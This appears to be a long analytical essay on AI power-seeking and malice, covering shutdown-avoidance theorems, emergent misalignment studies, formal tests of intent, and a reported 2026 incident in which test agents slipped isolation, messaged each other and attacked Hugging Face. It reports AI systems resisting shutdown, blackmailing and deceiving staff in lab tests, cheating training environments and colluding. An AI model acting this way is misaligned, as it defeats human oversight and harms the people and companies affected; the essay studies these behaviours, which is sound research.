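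The proof is a reply to the objection that people expect machines to seek power only because they picture them as human. The robot avoids being switched off because there is only one way to be off and many ways to be on. But the result depends on several assumptions.

"Most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with each arrangement counting equally. Developers try to choose a good reward function rather than pick an arrangement at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

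The agent also has to be optimal, which real trained systems rarely are in complicated environments. The shutdown result further assumes that the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no general reason to keep more options open. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for more realistic agents, but they have not proved this.

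They go further than their proof when they write that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They prove that being off is seldom the best outcome. Whether an agent can prevent it depends on which actions it has, and Deep Blue had none that could stop its operators from unplugging it. They also don't claim to understand formally when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others. Keeping options open can be harmless. In a room with a vase, the same mathematics suggests that an optimal agent will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can't put it back together.

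### The philosophers' objections

The philosophers David Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow criticised this part of the argument in 2024. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney summarises their objections and tries to defend as much of the claim as he can.

Thorstad examined the theorems and concluded that they neither show what they are supposed to nor strongly support fears of catastrophe. Gallow accepted that some intermediate goals are convergent but did not think power-seeking was one of them. He also warned against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone, but we learn nothing about what a machine will do. Tarsney reads both philosophers as finding that the claim lacks support, not as showing that it is false.

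Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow. One, for instance, assumes a world divided into separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources spent in one period produce resources in the next. He therefore starts by asking, more generally, whether we can predict what an agent will choose if all we know about its final goals is that it has some and pursues them rationally.

We can sometimes predict what an agent will choose without knowing what it wants. If one train ticket is valid only to Leeds and another to either Leeds or York, a traveller we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose the second. Travellers who want to go to Leeds can use either ticket, and the rest may prefer York. Tarsney proves a general version of this for any choice that keeps all the agent's existing options and adds new ones. He also proves that a rational agent with any preferences at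 all is almost certain to make a choice that widens its options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, and would even take a small risk to do so.

Survival roughly fits the pattern. A destroyed machine has no further influence on events. A machine that survives could do nothing and let events happen as they would have without it, or it could do something else, so it loses nothing by surviving.

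Real choices almost always close off some options while opening others. A more realistic measure of power would be how wide a range of options an agent has, even if it loses some old ones. Tarsney shows that an agent may be no more likely to choose power in this looser sense than not to.

He gives an example with three possible outcomes. If the agent goes up, the outcomes have chances of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between chances of 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one that prefers the second will go down. If we don't know which it prefers, it is equally likely to go either way, even though going down offers more choice.

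Tarsney also argues that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations we would have to know the agent's particular goals before we could predict what it will do. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, whose behavior is easier to predict from convergent goals. This makes the argument hard to test, because its predictions are most useful for systems that people would be afraid to try, rather than the limited ones they can safely experiment on.

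*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) attacks an earlier step. Bostrom argued that certain things would improve the chances of success for many different goals, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The objection is that the second claim does not follow from the first. A doctoral student could finish her thesis sooner by emptying her grandmother's savings account and hiring an assistant. She doesn't, because the thesis is not the only thing she cares about. In the same way, it is not enough to show that power would help a machine reach its goals. One also has to show that it would accept the disempowerment of all humanity as the price. (Amodei makes a related criticism when he questions whether a machine would pursue one goal so single-mindedly.)

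A defender can reply that the student holds back only because her grandmother is among the things she values. A machine whose objective leaves people out has no such reason, and giving it ten other goals will not help unless at least one of them protects people. I think this reply works, but it makes the whole argument depend on the objective leaving people out. If Grace is right that machines can learn human values fairly well, even a modest concern for people might outweigh the benefits of taking power.

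### Whether real systems have steady goals

The theorems also assume that the machine consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. Grace points out that a system can be good at producing a result without choosing this way. She imagines a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might reliably keep the house tidy, but it would not look for new ways to make the house tidier or acquire resources, such as a bank account, to do so.

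Grace places goal-directed systems on a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A system much further along improves the house, funds research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Businesses have some reason to move along the spectrum, because a machine that makes its own plans saves its owner work. But if the argument is right about the danger at the far end, they also have a reason to stop well before it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. Grace concludes that the strength of these pressures and the degree of goal-directedness that would be dangerous are empirical questions.

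*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in the mistakes of language models. A model that is steadily pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way on every attempt, whereas a "hot mess" should go wrong differently each time.

The method is easiest to explain with bathroom scales. Suppose one set always reads 2 kg too heavy. Another reads 2 kg too heavy half the time and 2 kg too light the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. For the first set, all of this is bias, meaning that the average reading is wrong. For the second, the average is exactly right and all the error is variance, meaning that the readings are scattered. In general:

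error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the first set of scales and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. In most experiments, each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

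On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern remained when Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into those longer and those shorter than the median. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably more scattered. On one question about the model being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt, which one would not expect from a model with a settled plan to avoid shutdown.

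The results for size were more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

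These figures are easy to misread because they are shares of the total error. If a small model has 20 units of bias-squared and 20 of variance, and a larger one has 3 and 7, incoherence rises from 50% to 70% even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against one version of the argument, in which a machine develops a stable goal of its own during training and pursues it through a long series of actions. The models in the study were not very good at carrying out long series of actions, and their mistakes did not usually follow a consistent pattern.

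The result counts much less against Russell's version, which concerns what happens when the objective is wrong. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues do not think the training objectives were seriously wrong for them. A rota program that followed its objective perfectly would have no variance, and it would give the residents zero hours of company every week. Hägele and colleagues make the same point by dividing bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, the second part will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors disappear.

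Incoherence may also be partly correctable. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about 1/32 of it, but the bias did not change. Giving models more room to reason also made most of them slightly more coherent. Averaging is much harder when a machine acts in the world, because it usually can't take an action 32 times and keep the average. But developers want machines that can finish long tasks, so they have good reason to look for other ways to correct errors. If they succeed, a machine with a wrong objective would also pursue it more effectively.

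Incoherent machines can hurt people without malice. A system that controls a chemical plant and opens the wrong valve once in a thousand shifts is dangerous even if it never opens the same one twice. But it would not try to defeat the safety systems, so ordinary engineering, such as alarms and backup valves, is much more likely to stop it than to stop a planner with a reason to get past them.

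## The case for keeping hostile dispositions in the argument

Russell's planner harms people because its objective leaves them out. But today's most capable AI systems are language models, which learn from text in which many people want to hurt others. That text also describes people who want to dominate, so it is at least a possible source of the wish that Pinker saw no reason for a machine to acquire.

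In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that hostile character belongs on the list of dangers. He does not expect training to usually produce it, but he thinks people who reason only from goals and incentives tend to overlook it.

### A villain by character

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Recognizing what sort of person a character is helps it predict that character's next line, so it learns to imitate many consistent characters, which researchers call personas. In post-training, developers reward the kinds of answer they want from an assistant. Amodei believes that post-training mostly selects from the personas the model can already play, and does less to give it a new goal.

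Amodei thinks a model might end up paranoid or violent if the selection goes wrong. A power-hungry model might resemble people who like the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than what such masterminds try to achieve.

Wanting power for its own sake differs from instrumental convergence, where a machine works out that power would help it reach some other goal. A man who joins the parish council to get a pothole mended may at first behave like one who joins because he likes being in charge, but the first will probably leave once the pothole is mended.

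Amodei disagrees with a common version of the power-seeking argument, in which developers train a model on many tasks, power helps with most of them, and the model learns to seek power everywhere. He objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof, and that it assumes a model has one narrow goal and chooses whatever means best serve it. He thinks real models are far more psychologically complicated. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it does not have to work out the method from the goal, just as an apprentice electrician is taught to switch off the supply before touching the wires.

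Dropping these assumptions does not reassure him much. In a footnote, he writes that it should make people less worried about the one familiar story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated. His own argument needs only the modest premises that training produces strange behaviour in models, and that some of this behaviour will be persistent and some destructive. He compares this with bringing up children. Nearly everyone learns not to hurt other people, but a few do terrible things because of their brains, their experiences or some grievance. With AI, the same fault could turn up in many places at once, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few underlying models.

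### Whether he misstates the argument

The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it a straw man to charge that arguments about AI risk assume a machine with one narrow goal. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people use the example of a machine whose only goal is paper clips because it is easy to follow, and that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine that scores 2 points for a paper clip, 3 for a staple and 1,000 for a giant mechanical clock has more varied goals, but people still add nothing to its score.

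Yudkowsky is right about this, so "narrow" is the wrong word. But his argument doesn't answer Amodei's other point, that a trained model may not choose its actions by asking what would produce the best overall outcome. thezvi replies that a system guided by virtues would also conclude that it should grow more powerful, and that one guided by rules would too, unless its designers had made it rather stupid. That conclusion is too hasty, because many moral traditions count restraint as a virtue, and a rule against seizing control is the sort of rule a developer would write.

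thezvi has a better argument about the future. On this view, the complicated psychology of present models is a way of coping with their limitations, and it will fall away as the limitations do, much as people act more nearly optimally in a field they have mastered. If so, observations of today's models are a poor guide to the ones that everybody is worried about. The *Hot Mess* study found that models' mistakes became more scattered when they reasoned for longer, which does not look like the start of such a change, but it tested models that were far from mastering their hardest tasks. So the disagreement comes down to whether personas will survive large gains in capability, and no experiment has settled that.

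Harlan Stewart, another critic thezvi quotes, complains that Amodei never says which critics he is answering and puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Stewart thinks a company that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't. The complaint has some force, because Amodei faults the pessimists for falling short of "definitive proof" yet offers nothing close to proof for his own version and does not think he needs to. But he is asking for proof of their claim that disaster is inevitable, and that claim needs more support than the claim that disaster is possible.

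### How much of this is malice

Amodei's examples sound more malicious than most of them are. The table sorts them by what the machine would be trying to do.

| Example | What the machine would be after | Relation between aim and harm |
|---|---|---|
| It has read many stories about AIs that rebel, and acts like one | Playing the part | Malice only if the part includes wanting people to suffer |
| It decides to exterminate people because they eat animals | Protecting animals, or punishing people | Harm as a means; malice if punishment is the whole point |
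| It concludes that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players | Winning | Harm as a means, because of a mistake about what is real |
| It has a paranoid personality | Safety from imagined enemies | Harm as a means |
| It has a violent personality | Hurting people | Malice, if it wants the hurt for its own sake |
| It has a power-hungry personality | Power for its own sake | Harm as a means or a side effect |
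| In a laboratory test, Claude blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down | Staying in operation | Harm as a means |
| In another, training data suggested that Anthropic was evil, and Claude deceived its staff | Undermining people it took to be evil | Harm as a means |

Only the violent personality is a fairly clear case of malice, and two others might become malicious depending on the details. The "evil mastermind" is harder to classify, because someone who enjoys the role may want only its trappings and not care whether anyone suffers. But if they also enjoy frightening people, then the harm is part of what they want.

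Most of the harm in the table is intentional. None of the examples is a plain accident, although a machine with an unstable personality might do damage without any settled aim. A paranoid machine would try to get past the people in its way, as a burglar would, and it might be harder to bargain with because the threat it fears does not exist.

### What happened when researchers trained models on bad code

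The best evidence that a model can acquire something like a bad character is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published a version of the work in *Nature* the following year. They took models already trained to be helpful and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, on about 6,000 requests for help with programming, each followed by code with a security hole in it.

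The fine-tuned models then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. The lower figure is a better guide to how a model behaves when nobody has picked the questions, and it still means that training on bad code affected answers about other things.

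As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code had hardly changed, so the model could not simply have been learning that bad code goes with bad answers. The difference was the apparent reason for writing the code. A locksmith who shows a class how to open a cheap lock is teaching, but if he fits that lock to a customer's front door without mentioning how easily it opens, the customer might reasonably wonder what else he would do.

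Some made-up numbers show how this reasoning could work. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious. A malicious programmer leaves a hole in the code without mentioning it 90% of the time, and an ordinary one does so 1% of the time. After a single example, the chance that the author is malicious rises from 1% to about 48%:

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer will supply it equally often, so the chance stays at 1%. A language model presumably doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it has learned from text in which the same people tend to do several bad things, so evidence about an author's character in one area could affect what the model writes in others.

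The control therefore suggests that models respond to the apparent intent behind their training data, which is far from showing that the fine-tuned model has malicious intentions of its own.

The result also did not hold when Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. Versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the expected pattern. He did find a difference in the expected direction when he measured how the first step of training would push the model, but it was only about 7% as large as the push that both sets of data had in common.

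Amodei describes a similar effect in an Anthropic experiment, which used real training environments where Claude could pass by cheating, although its instructions told it not to. After cheating, Claude went on to other destructive behaviour, as if it had concluded that it must be a "bad person". Anthropic fixed this by changing the instructions to invite cheating, on the grounds that it would help the company understand its training environments. The same cheating then no longer implied a bad character. Presenting the code as teaching material had a similar effect in Betley's experiment.

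### The "toxic persona"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the character inside the network. They went well beyond bad code, fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

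Wang and colleagues got the same kind of result with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score. Because a score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, they took this as a hint that the training was drawing on something the model already had.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers the network computes as it processes text. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these features, a method known as steering, and observed how this affected the answers.

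Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the strongest was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters who would plausibly give that advice, and that the model takes on these characters' other habits too.

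The rest of the ten features are less sinister. Several concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcasm in fiction, and others respond to scathing reviews and to jokes about what not to do. Even the toxic persona, when strengthened, produced the style of "a comically evil character". Strengthening it also led to more suggestions of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for satire did produce errors. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona while working out an answer, which would be odd if they were hiding malice.

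The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and training it on the same number of correct answers about health left 0.5%. Such a quick reversal would be surprising in a person, but less so in a model if fine-tuning had mainly changed which of several existing characters it was likely to play.

### Was the persona there before?

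Wang and colleagues chose their features by comparing models before and after the bad training, so the features might partly reflect its results. Nadaf looked for the persona in a model that nobody had yet fine-tuned to misbehave. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same passage twice, once with an instruction saying that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction saying that the speaker was careful. Any difference in the network's activity over the passage therefore had to come from how the speaker was described.

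He did this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and found that the differences lay in similar directions. Their overlap averaged 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. He also compared writing styles, such as formal and casual, and found that about 82% of the shared persona structure lay outside the structure for style. This is the most direct evidence that the persona is more than a tone of voice.

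Nadaf then blocked these persona directions while he fine-tuned the model on bad data. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made almost no difference. When he added the persona directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

As Nadaf acknowledges, the experiment has a serious weakness, because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour he was training it on. The block may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character, which would explain why none appeared. Blocking the directions after training removed only about a third of the misaligned answers. Other parts of the network may have produced the rest, or blocking may work less well at that stage, and the experiment does not show which. Nadaf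 also tested only one model, which had already been through post-training, so he cannot say whether the structure comes from human writing, as Amodei's account holds, or from post-training.

### Why one evil character is too simple

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that whether a fine-tuned model behaves badly depends heavily on the question, whereas a model that had become an evil character might be expected to be evil about everything. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how close each was to the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. Another model then scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

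Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was -0.73 between distance and evilness. A value of -1 would mean that every step away from the training data came with a less evil answer, and 0 would mean no consistent trend. Li and colleagues grouped the questions and averaged the scores in each group before calculating the correlation. This removes much of the variation between individual questions, so the figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer.

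Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with ordinary ones that they had instructed to be evil. For four models, the average correlation was about -0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and only -0.08 with the instruction. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. But for Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was -0.65 after fine-tuning and -0.66 with the instruction, so this measure did not distinguish the two in that model.

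Two further results count against a single source of evil in the network. Rewriting training examples in another format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The researchers also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but the one for insecure code had almost no similarity to the one for medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

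These findings are compatible with Nadaf's if a persona can appear in some contexts and not in others. Li and colleagues show that the subject and format of a question strongly affect how much of the bad character appears in the model's answers, but they do not show that the model has no representation of such a character.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that bad training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They asked models to answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people, rating each item from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. After training on insecure code, it did so for 73%, and it was less likely to give the same answer twice in the same role. Its characters had become cruder and less consistent. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so some of the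 damage comes from the fine-tuning itself. On this account, the model's villain may be partly a caricature, because the model has become worse at playing any character.

Models fine-tuned on bad data do not all describe themselves as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of bad data, then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the well-behaved AI every time.

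The second group did give harmful answers. When asked each question ten times, the version trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions. When the insecure-code version was shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more typical only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

People also do cruel things while thinking well of themselves, so this does not rule out a motive, but it makes a model's description of itself poor evidence either way. A model may call itself evil only because it is continuing in character, or kind because it has kept the polite self-description from its original training. Early evidence from inside the network supports this. Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so training could change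 one while barely affecting the other.

### Training a model to say what it does not believe

The bad examples don't have to be harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted the answers by how wrong they were. For example, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid was a mild error, and saying it floats in the Gulf of Mexico was an extreme one. Models trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, while those trained on the most extreme errors did so more than 60% of the time.

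Wrong sums harm nobody, so the model cannot have learned a disposition to hurt people from their content. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between what a model outputs and what it still represents as true. After training, the models wrote the wrong answers, but when the researchers gave them a choice of answers, the models still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones.

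The researchers tested the idea by teaching models 12 false claims about the world, one at a time, using two kinds of training data. In the first, the model only asserted the claim. The second described a whole world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, so that the model had something coherent to believe. The second kind produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. Among models trained on the first kind, those that still represented the true fact most strongly were also the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 after excluding one claim about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

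This looks a lot like the teaching-material control. Someone who says a train leaves at six when it leaves at five is lying if they know the right time and mistaken if they don't. Human writing associates lying with other bad behaviour, so a model that learned to lie might well take on the rest of a liar's character. But a correlation cannot show that this happened, because training a model to contradict what it knows might disturb it in some way unrelated to character.

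Existing checks would miss the difference between the two kinds of training data. Content filters flagged hardly any of the false claims. A method that looks for traits such as dishonesty in the network's activity rated both kinds about the same, even though one caused more misalignment. That method seems to detect falsehood, which both kinds contained.

### Motive, style or direction

When researchers call these models "evil", they can mean that a model wants people to suffer, that its text reads as if written by someone who does, or that its network contains a direction that makes such text more likely.

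The evidence for directions is good, at least in the models researchers have examined. Strengthening certain directions makes answers worse, and weakening them often makes answers better. But finding a direction that controls a behaviour does not show whether the behaviour comes from a wish to do harm.

There is also good evidence for a character that appears in the text. The sarcasm features, the comic-book villainy and the large effect of format all point to it, and Nadaf's comparison suggests that it is more than a manner of speaking. The evidence for a motive is much weaker. Most of these studies judged a model by its written answers, and Wang and colleagues included "malicious intent" in their definition of a misaligned answer. Malicious intent in a reply may belong only to the character, as it does in Iago's speeches, so a grader who finds it there has not shown that the model has a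 malicious motive.

The definition of malice suggests a better experiment. Researchers could give a misaligned model a real choice of actions and vary whether anybody would be hurt. If the model wants harm for its own sake, it should lose interest in an action once it learns that the action hurts nobody, and look for one that does. A model that is only playing a villain would have less reason to change course, since it can play the role just as well either way. If the harm is a means to something else, the model should stop choosing harmful actions when it can get that thing without hurting anyone.

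Researchers could also remove the effect of style by having the model choose between numbered options, which leaves no room for threats or jokes. If steering the model to strengthen the toxic persona direction changed its choices, and kept changing them when the options and rewards were different, the direction would be affecting more than the tone of the model's prose.

Amodei's worry applies even before the result is known. Language models increasingly act by writing text that can serve as commands to other programs. A model that plays a villain in a chat window produces a nasty paragraph, but one that plays the same role with access to a company's servers might write an instruction to delete the backups. The backups would then be gone whether or not anything in the neural network had wanted the company to suffer.

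## How to tell whether an AI system meant to do harm

If an AI system deletes a company's backups, the company will want to know whether the system meant to. Courts often have to decide whether a person meant to do something. They cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, so they need definitions of intent that a jury can apply to what the defendant said and did. Computer scientists have written definitions of intent for software, and these do not depend on the "real" motives that Searle thought machines lacked.

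### The law's grades of intent

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. Suppose a landlord turns off a tenant's heating in January and she falls ill. If he wanted her to fall ill, he acted purposely. If he only wanted to save on fuel but was practically certain she would fall ill, he acted knowingly. He was reckless if he saw a serious risk and ignored it, and negligent if he missed a risk that any reasonable landlord would have noticed.

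Purpose does not require malice. The landlord may have wanted his tenant to fall ill only so that the tenant would move out and he could sell the flat. He still acted with purpose, as the burglar did when he locked up the watchman.

An AI system may know that its action will cause harm without wanting the harm. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate direct intent, where the agent desires the outcome, from indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. They draw on Hal Ashton, whose example is a man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. He indirectly intends murder, even though the passengers' deaths don't help him get the money. By that standard, Hawking's engineers indirectly intended to drown the ants if they knew about the anthill. Two people can therefore agree about everything an AI system did and still disagree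 about whether it intended harm, because one means direct intent and the other means both kinds.

### A definition in words and symbols

Ward and colleagues say that an agent directly intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. For example, if Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow without her, she intends them to grow.

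In another example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knows it will burn.

Without its refinements, the definition looks like this in symbols:

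EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O fixed as a would make it)

Here *a* is what the agent did, *b* is something else it could have done, and *O* is the outcome. EU is expected utility, meaning how well the agent expects to do on average by its own standards. The agent intends *O* if the inequality holds for some *b* and *O* contains nothing superfluous. Without the second condition, Bob would count as intending "getting the money and destroying the car" merely because he intends to get the money.

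Suppose Hawking's engineers value the electricity from their dam at 100 and building it costs them 30, so building is worth 70 to them and not building is worth 0. If the ants were going to drown either way, these values would not change and the engineers would still build, so they do not intend the ants to drown. If the electricity were going to arrive either way, not building would be worth 100 and they would not build, so they do intend to get the electricity. We can reach the first answer more quickly by noting that the engineers would still flood the valley if no ants lived there, which makes the harm a side effect.

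This definition does not separate harm as a means from malice. A burglar who locks up a watchman and someone who locks him up out of hatred both intend the harm, and neither would bother if he were already locked up. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the agent would still do the harm if it were possible but served no other goal.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for finishing its round, but a rival robot gets in its way so often that it finishes only half the time. The delivery robot can disable the rival, but doing so takes time and lowers its score by 1 point.

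| Situation | Expected score if it leaves the rival alone | Expected score if it disables the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can obstruct it | 5 | 9 |
| The rival is about to break down anyway | 10 | 9 |
| The rival cannot obstruct it | 10 | 9 |
| The rival cannot obstruct it, but the robot scores 3 for damaging it | 10 | 12 |

The robot disables a rival that can obstruct it, but would not do so if the rival were about to break down anyway, so it intends the harm. It leaves a rival alone if that rival cannot obstruct it, so the harm is a means to another goal. Only a robot that scores points for the damage itself would disable a harmless rival, and of the cases in the table, that is the closest to malice.

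### Harder cases

Ward and colleagues built on a definition of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If either of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. A simple test applied to each death separately would therefore find that he intends neither. The solution is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all guaranteed. Here that set is both deaths, so he intends both.

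The answer can also depend on whether closely linked events are counted as one event or several. In the trolley problem, somebody pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. His death does not help the five, so it is a side effect. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The person at the lever therefore intends the trolley to hit him, but intends his death only if the hit and the death count as one event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on this choice, and suggest counting them as one event when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

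Intent also depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes prefer to judge blame by what the agent should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warning can't excuse himself by saying he thought it was safe. This standard is close to the legal idea of negligence.

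### Trying the test on real systems

Researchers can't directly observe a machine's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour. A researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that this version gives the same results as their definition if the system always chooses the best action, however its situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

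Researchers applied a test of intention to a program that others had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was put directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level anyway. The program had learned to go right, and according to the test it had never intended to get the coin.

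Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas straight away, but kept trying if the user mentioned apples. It therefore intended the user to say "banana", rather than just name a fruit.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implausibly implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user about explosives and stopped because the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, but put more weight on avoiding harm once the explosive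 was explicitly mentioned. In either case, the extra sentence changed more than the one fact the researchers meant to change.

Language models are also inconsistent, as the *Hot Mess* study found, so a researcher would have to run each version of a situation many times before treating a difference in responses as evidence of intent.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a practice target using a specific weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the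 road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which leaves open whether they acted with malice.

The first accounts of the motive were fairly reassuring. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had denied any malicious intent and that the models had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article also claimed in a heading that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

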